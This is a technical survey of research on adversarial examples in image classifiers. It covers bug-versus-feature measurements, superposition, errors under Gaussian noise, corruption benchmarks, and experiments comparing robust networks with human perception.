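In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are bugs. They attacked one network, then ran the original and altered pictures through four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the change barely affected the other networks. Crawford's team calls such an example an adversarial bug, because it exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

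They also found that random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes left the wrong label in place on 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples. The same changes restored the correct label 85.7% of the time on examples made with Nakkiran's method.

The share of bugs depends heavily on the attacker's budget. The table gives the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1, for networks trained in three ways:

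| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on robustified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

At the smallest perturbation budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, while PGD finds shared weaknesses once the budget is large enough.

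Crawford and colleagues also tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But an attacker still needed an average change of only about 3/255 to exploit the shared weaknesses, compared with about 13/255 for an adversarially trained network. Since the method reduced the bugs without making the shared weaknesses harder to exploit, the two probably have different causes.

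In their tests, ordinary training on the robustified pictures produced a much less robust network than adversarial training did. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. At 3/255 the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%. The larger budget is much harsher than any in the original experiment, because changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and Ilyas and colleagues stopped at 0.5. But Li and colleagues had also found weak robustness at 4/255, with 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suggested that part of the vulnerability must come from the model, not just the data.

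At a perturbation limit of 8/255, more than 90% of successful attacks on the robustified network were not bugs. Most should have been bugs if the remaining weakness came from quirks of individual networks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training found fragile patterns in the supposedly robust pictures. A robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones, and ordinary training doesn't force a network to combine them in the robust way.

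All these figures are based on the assumption that a change which affects several networks must involve a predictive pattern in the data. But the same change could also affect networks with the same architecture and training because they share a flaw.

### Superposition and interference

One possible shared flaw comes from compression. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a property, such as "mentions a dog", that the network represents as a direction in its internal activity. When features outnumber dimensions, some of these directions must overlap.

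In the simplest case, a network stores two features in a single number by adding the first and subtracting the second. If the first has a value of 0.8 and the second is absent, the number is 0.8. The network treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second, so it recovers both values correctly in this example. It makes a mistake only when both features are present, which is rare if most features are absent most of the time.

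An attacker can create combinations of features that almost never occur naturally. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps slightly with those of 100 unrelated features, so that each adds 0.05 times its own value to the cat score. The network subtracts 0.2 from the score to suppress this interference. If one of the 100 features has a value of 1, it contributes 0.05, and the network correctly finds no cat. If an attacker instead raises all 100 features by 0.1, they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which leaves a false cat score of 0.3. Both changes have an ℓ2 size of 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of 2014, but superposition explains why unrelated features would affect the cat score.

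Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were absent, since networks store more features when each is rare. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and an ordinary network they examined had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

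They also offer another explanation for the results from the mislabelled training sets. If a perturbation works by activating many genuinely useful features at once, a new network could learn from that combination. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues' result doesn't rule out superposition as the cause of adversarial examples.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first posted in October 2025, used interference to explain transfer. Their small networks had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, using a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If *W*ₑ holds the weights leading into that layer, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the directions for the true and target classes, the best ℓ2 attack is

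$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The attack therefore changes each input according to how much its direction overlaps with the line between the two classes, even if the input belongs to neither. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

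How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on correlations in the data. When inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes had a fixed circular order in the data, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

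The vulnerability in this task came from compression, since it disappeared when the hidden layer was large enough. Transfer alone is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation exploits a predictive pattern, which is a problem for Crawford and colleagues' measure. But the explanations are hard to separate even here, because if neighbouring classes tend to appear together, evidence for one also helps predict the other and could count as a useful feature.

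Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) tried to reconcile the two accounts. Elimadi gave the small reconstruction network 30 strong features to serve as robust ones and 70 weak features to serve as non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while networks with ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network give up its fragile features, leaving fewer to store.

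The data almost guaranteed this result. At the highest sparsity level, an active strong feature had a value of about 5.7 and an active weak one about 0.19, while the attack budget was roughly 1. An attacker could create or erase several weak features at once, so the network gained little by representing them. The weak features also had no label to predict, because the task was reconstruction. But if the proposed order of events is right, the drop in superposition after adversarial training could be a side effect of losing fragile features rather than the reason the network becomes robust.

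### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18 classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a classifier's internal activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

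Both findings are consistent with superposition but are only indirect evidence for it. A robust classifier might be easier to rebuild because it has given up its fragile features, as in Elimadi's account. The reliability of sparse autoencoders is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

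Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition more directly, by inserting a narrow layer before the final step of an image classifier. They checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack affected the scores of classes other than the true and target ones. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89. When it had ten, attacks still succeeded, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3%.

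Stevinson and colleagues saw a similar trend without the narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference in the final layer thus explains a lot about attacks on heavily compressed classifiers and little about attacks on less compressed ones. Earlier layers may also have interference, which this test did not measure. The researchers claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

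### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Ilyas and colleagues' central claim, that standard attacks on image classifiers change patterns that help a new network recognize unaltered pictures, has held up. Nakkiran's PGD experiments support it, and Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy from their own shifted-label set. The claim does not hold for every adversarial example, and the robustified pictures still contained fragile patterns. Superposition can cause vulnerability in small artificial networks, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause in an ordinary image classifier.

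To compare the two causes, researchers would need to reduce superposition in a real classifier without changing its training data, its clean accuracy or the patterns it relies on. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to control superposition in such networks. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, a classifier with less superposition should still be easy to fool, because an attacker can reverse those patterns regardless of how the network stores them. If superposition is the main cause, the classifier should become much harder to fool. A partial improvement would let researchers estimate how much each cause contributes. They could then build a shifted-label training set from the attacks that still worked and test whether a new network learns to recognize real pictures by training on it.

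## Adversarial examples as ordinary errors near noisy inputs

Accounts based on fragile features or superposition try to explain why an accurate network misclassifies pictures so similar to ones it gets right. In 2018 and 2019, several researchers, many of them at Google, argued that such failures are to be expected, because every classifier makes some mistakes, and in a space with thousands of dimensions even a small set of mistakes can lie close to almost every input. If so, adversarial examples are not a special security hole or puzzle, and researchers should work on the ordinary mistakes.

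### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first posted as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. It could do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

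The team trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD with the projection step changed to keep each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. When the team repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

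On a globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface is about 1.27 radii from the equator. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, wherever the pole is placed. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045 radii, so the cap that covers the top 1% begins at a height of only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 radii. Most points are therefore about 0.1 radii from the cap.

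No other arrangement of the errors does better. Mathematicians proved in 1977 that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. A classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong therefore has errors at an average distance of roughly

$$d \approx \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

at most, where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever a network made enough errors to measure, its average distance was close to this limit.

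The simplest design shows how a very accurate network can still have adversarial examples. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, which must all lie between 0.59 and 1 for the network to be perfect. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker causes an error by moving the point towards axes whose coefficients don't cancel out. When the same design was trained on 50 million points, every coefficient was within the range and the network had no adversarial examples.

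The task can still be solved despite the bound. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points within a certain distance of each other. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold just above 1.41 links the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. After modest training, the resulting classifier makes almost no errors, with or without an attack.

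Real pictures are also not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of MNIST digits and is 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry allowed far more robustness than the network had. Mądry and colleagues' network made twice as many ordinary errors, but its nearest ones appeared to be about 5.0 away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

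### From noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to real pictures in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They started from the observation that networks misclassify some pictures with random noise added, including ones that people recognize easily.

Suppose a picture lies at distance *d* from a flat decision boundary, and someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. Along any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The share of noisy copies that cross is therefore

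$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If σ = 0.1 and the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√*n*, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 39 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). On the larger picture, the nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. A person sees heavy noise in a misclassified noisy copy and no change in the nearest error, although both lie across the same boundary.

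To see whether real networks fit, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the copies of each test picture, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures came close to the flat-boundary prediction, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks alike. On one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. (An attack that would accept any wrong label needed a change of only 0.024. A picture has many boundaries near it, and the formula describes one at a time.)

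The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the pattern least well. Its errors were farther away than its performance in noise predicted, so adversarial training had done more than make it resistant to noise. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In "pepper" noise, which blacks out or whitens random pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

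If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is a theorem that holds for any classifier. For the clean picture, the link between the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error is an observation about networks whose boundaries happen to be nearly flat.

The formula relates two kinds of error but doesn't explain why either occurs. A network could get 1% of the noisy copies wrong because it relies on fragile patterns, which would make this account compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues.

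### Invisible detail, fog and contrast

In the 2019 *Distill* discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that the fragile-features hypothesis is a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. Under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, models perform poorly because they rely on superficial patterns that the shift destroys. An adversarial perturbation is the worst case of such a shift.

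Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the finest detail. This experiment, the main evidence in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used no adversarial attack. The pictures look uniformly grey until someone amplifies the contrast, yet a network classified 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes. With the opposite filter, which leaves little more than blobs of colour, networks still scored over 30%.

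Gilmer and Hendrycks also denied that adversarial training makes networks robust in any general sense. They reported that it had cut accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. In Ford and colleagues' results, those figures belong to the most severe loss of contrast, and the fall in the thickest fog was from 76.6% to 44.2%. The slip doesn't affect the argument. These are average accuracies over five levels of severity on CIFAR-10:

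| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noisy pictures (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the scale of detail that each corruption affects. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast change broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training and noise training both make a network rely on the broad areas instead of fine detail. When the researchers added noise to only the broadest patterns, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two, but it did far worse than them when the noise was in only the finest detail.

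The explanation is incomplete. Training on artificial noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog should have helped against fog, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for Ilyas's team, welcomed the filtering experiment as another case of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. They agreed that ℓp changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. But they disagreed about the history, writing that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose, not as a sign of useful patterns in the data. This is a fair defence of their paper's novelty, but they still conceded most of Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument that researchers should stop concentrating on small gradient-based perturbations.

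### Corruption tests as a replacement

The proposed new measure was a model's accuracy on pictures that differ from its training data in many ordinary ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known version, which applies 15 corruptions such as blur, snow and compression at five levels of severity. They point out that speech researchers already prioritized street noise and background chatter over adversarial audio because such noise is always present and remains a problem.

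Ford and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defence report its accuracy on corrupted pictures alongside the usual scores. They argued that this accuracy is easy to measure, since a tester only has to run the model and count the errors. Finding the true nearest error is computationally intractable in general, and weak attacks had misled the field for years. The group tested several broken ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on pictures with Gaussian noise, and none did better than an undefended network. This simple test could have shown the defences' designers that something was wrong without their having to invent an adaptive attack.

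Corruption tests can also be fragile. One ImageNet network classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% of the published JPEG versions of the same pictures. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed that difference to fool a network.

### Attackers look for rare errors

A security researcher will object that average accuracy is the wrong measure. The two-sphere network made no errors on 20 million random inputs, but an attacker could still find an error near any starting point.

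Ford and colleagues answer that a model which fails on randomly corrupted pictures is already insecure, so there is no point in claiming worst-case protection until those failures are gone. They are right, but a low error rate in noise proves little about worst-case protection. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the noisy copies, and any other shape brings some of them closer. A high error rate therefore proves that errors are near whatever the boundary's shape, but a low one doesn't rule out nearby errors if the boundary isn't flat.

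Even with a flat boundary, sampling soon becomes impractical. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of a picture with σ = 0.1 and the network gets all of them right. Its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, so the test rules out errors only within about 0.27. Ruling them out to a distance of 0.5, the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used, would mean showing that the error rate is below 1 in 3 million, for every picture. Stronger noise makes errors common enough to count, but then the tester has to assume that the boundary stays flat over a longer distance, and the MNIST network shows that this can fail. (Randomized smoothing doesn't need this assumption.)

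The objection is weaker when attackers don't need subtle changes. Yin and colleagues found that adding simple wave patterns to ImageNet pictures raised error rates above 90% while leaving the content recognizable. An attacker could use such a pattern without the model's weights or trial queries. For the uploader of forbidden pictures or the pirate in the 2018 paper on realistic attackers, a broad set of corruptions is arguably a better security test than perturbations within a small ℓ∞ budget. But it is a poor test for an attacker who has the weights and needs to get a particular file through, as in the attack on Gmail's scanner.

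### Whether gains carry over

If the two kinds of robustness were one property, progress on either would show up in both. Recent results are mixed.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against treating robustness as a single property. The researchers tracked 231 image models while adapting them to new tasks. On one dataset of everyday objects, accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of just 1/255 peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. In a separate test, they trained models on one style of picture and tested them on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and fell with ordinary accuracy, with no such trade-off. The researchers suggest that different mechanisms underlie robustness to attacks and robustness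 to changes in style. Tracking only the style test would therefore have missed that the models were becoming easier to attack.

Larger models and data sets reduce ordinary failures. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on coloured masks, inserted objects, corruptions and artistic renderings. The failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 for each tenfold increase in model size, although the two effects overlap because the larger models tended to be trained on more data. The paper calls all of these changes attacks, but none is found by following a gradient, so we can't tell from the results whether scale also moves the nearest error farther from the input.

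Adversarial training sometimes makes networks more accurate on corrupted images. Mouton and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on deliberately degraded retinal scans from 27.7% to 60.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean scans by about ten points. It helped on four of their five medical tasks, all except pneumonia X-rays. They had not tried training the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap with less loss of accuracy on clean scans. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, did worse than the original in most tests on naturally difficult pictures.

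Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a reason why the sign can change. They study classifiers that can use either a true feature, such as the shape of a bird, or a misleading one, such as the water usually found behind water birds. If the misleading feature matches the label in nearly all the training data and is easier to learn, training on perturbed data makes the classifier rely on it more. If the true feature is easier to learn, the same training helps. When the match is only moderate, training with ℓ∞ perturbations helps in a wide range of cases. The analysis covers linear classifiers on synthetic data, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but does not predict which one a particular image model will have.

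Corruption scores have a similar problem. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work that found only a weak relationship between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to natural changes in the data. It also cites a later finding that the relationship is much stronger when the tests use a wide range of corruptions. A model trained to handle a few kinds of blur and noise may do no better on images from a new hospital or an unfamiliar street, just as a model trained against small ℓ∞ perturbations may fail in fog.

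## Comparing networks with human vision

Attack tests and corruption tests both use human vision as the standard, because a network's answer counts as an error only if people would still give the original label. Researchers usually assume that they would. Since 2018, some have tested this assumption, using adversarial examples to measure how closely networks resemble human vision. These researchers consider a network successful if it predicts people's errors or learns features that are useful for other tasks, even if robust accuracy doesn't improve.

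### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of flashing patterns, and chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

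Each perturbation pushed ten networks at once towards the wrong label. The team also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. A perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10. People could see the changes, but with enough time they generally still recognized the object.

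As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The upright version fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped version changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Their error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment appears to use the same data.

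Another condition used a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40 and images for which neither label was right. For example, someone sorting cats from dogs might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people chose the label the perturbation targeted more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people resist these perturbations when given more time because it lets the brain use its feedback connections, which the networks lack. But when Veerabadran's team asked 50 other people to tell cats from dogs with unlimited time, the participants still got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% for the flipped control. The large perturbations may simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

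### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller perturbations, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class. In one experiment, with 396 people, the second copy had the first copy's perturbation, mirrored. In another, with 389 people, the two perturbations aimed at different classes, such as "sheep" and "chair", neither of which was in the photograph.

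In both experiments, people chose the networks' favoured copy about 55% to 57% of the time, averaged over the four budgets. The sheep-and-chair design rules out a general preference for the clearer or more distorted copy, because people's choices changed with the question.

The effect is real but small. At a budget of 2, people's answers matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make it. People also made few errors when classifying a single altered picture, even at a budget of 16. Both teams warned that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more trustworthy, but neither tested this.

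The result somewhat supports the idea that perturbations contain patterns related to the target class, since there is no reason to expect a quirk of one network to push people towards "sheep". But the team designed its perturbations to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns the networks share. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the examples Nakkiran built, which don't transfer between networks.

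Forced-choice experiments can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a network's label for an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for which images and labels were used.

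### Perturbations designed with robust networks

The effects on people are far larger when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The main results use an ℓ2 budget of 30 on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, more than four times as large, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognizing objects.

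When perturbations were designed only to push the robust network away from the correct label, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When they were designed to push it toward a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no more effect than leaving the picture unchanged.

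Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the original label, but the changes were visible, and showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference. One could equally say that many of the pictures now showed a different animal. In a security test, that would mean the budget was too large, but for Gaziv and colleagues it was the main finding, because the network had provided an efficient way to change what people see. Even the standard budget of 8/255 can be too large for a security test. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that people saw as a road at that budget.

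The match was incomplete, since people needed perturbations about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did. Training with a larger perturbation budget also didn't always help. Networks trained with a budget of 3 produced more effective perturbations than those trained with a budget of 1 or 10.

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used the same method to make pictures easier to recognize. They changed each picture to raise a robust network's score for the correct class, then showed it to people for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy on 16 kinds of animal rose from 75% to 84%, while three standard photo-enhancement tools had no significant effect despite making larger changes. The network's score for the correct class on unaltered pictures also predicted which ones people would get wrong, better than earlier measures of difficulty.

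The team then taught people to tell four kinds of moth apart. One group started with easier, enhanced pictures and gradually moved to harder, less altered ones, while a control group saw random unaltered pictures. On new, unaltered pictures, the first group scored 60% and the control group 47%. For skin lesions, the scores were 47% and 38%. The enhancements seem to have drawn learners' attention to features that distinguish the classes, such as a spot on the moth's wing. The enhancements can also hide real variety, because strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles tended to become smooth blobs.

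### Why robust gradients look meaningful

These experiments work because a robust network's gradient shows which changes would make a picture look more like a given class to people. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) calls such gradients perceptually aligned. Changing a picture along an ordinary network's gradient towards "dog" usually just makes it grainy, while following a robust network's gradient adds features that people associate with dogs.

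Tsipras and colleagues explained this by what people and robust networks both ignore. Adversarial training teaches a network to disregard small changes that people also disregard, so raising its "dog" score takes a change that people are more likely to notice. The mathematics points the same way. For a small ℓ2 budget, the loss under the worst perturbation is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

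Adversarial training penalizes a long gradient. If part of the gradient points in a direction in which real pictures hardly vary, that part makes the gradient longer without helping the network classify real pictures, so training tends to remove it. The rest points towards changes that occur among real pictures.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) develop a version of this account in which natural images form a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. If a network is more robust to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it, its gradient must lie roughly along the surface. They also describe a regime of "excessive robustness", which fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that a larger training budget can be worse.

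Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing, like adversarial training, can produce such gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reported them in networks trained against very small perturbations, which kept nearly normal accuracy but were not very robust. A meaningful gradient is therefore poor evidence of high robust accuracy. It is also limited evidence of human-like vision. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautioned that claims of such a likeness rested mostly on visualizations.

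### Robust features on new tasks

If robust networks learn better features, those features should also help with tasks the networks weren't trained for. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 collections of pictures. In the fixed-feature version, they kept an ImageNet network's weights unchanged and trained only a new classifier on its second-to-last layer. In the full version, they continued training the whole network. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures for some of the collections:

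| New task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full training, ordinary | Full training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

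The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, so their gains on other tasks are surprising. But more than half of the average gain with fixed features comes from the two CIFAR collections, and the average gain with full training is less than one point. Salman and colleagues also chose the best training budget for each task, a setting the ordinary networks didn't have. They confirmed each choice with new training runs, so lucky choices alone don't explain the gains.

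The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference. CIFAR images are tiny and have no fine detail even when enlarged to ImageNet size, so a robust network loses nothing by missing it. When the team shrank images from the other datasets to CIFAR size before enlarging them, the differences between tasks largely disappeared. This suggests that robust networks rely on coarse patterns and do best when images contain nothing else, which is a simpler explanation than human-like vision.

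Better accuracy on a new task also doesn't mean that robustness carries over. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) tested networks on corrupted pictures and found that fixed features kept part of the original network's robustness. After full training, architecture mattered more than the methods used to make the original network robust, although the comparison covered only two architectures.

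### Inputs that only the network recognizes

An adversarial perturbation is a change that affects a network but not people. A network can also ignore changes that people consider important. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural picture at a chosen stage of the network. The result is a model metamer, an input that the network treats as equivalent to the original from that stage onwards. Ilyas and colleagues had made their robustified pictures in much the same way, but started from other photographs.

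About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories. When the metamers were matched to natural pictures at a late stage of an ordinary network, people's accuracy was close to chance and many of the metamers looked like noise, though the networks still recognized them. People recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks much more easily, but training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. For every network tested, people still found late-stage metamers harder to recognize than natural pictures.

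Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). Two other networks were about equally robust, but people recognized the metamers of one far better than those of the other. Something about adversarial training makes networks more like people, but robust accuracy doesn't measure it well.

### Disagreements between robust networks and people

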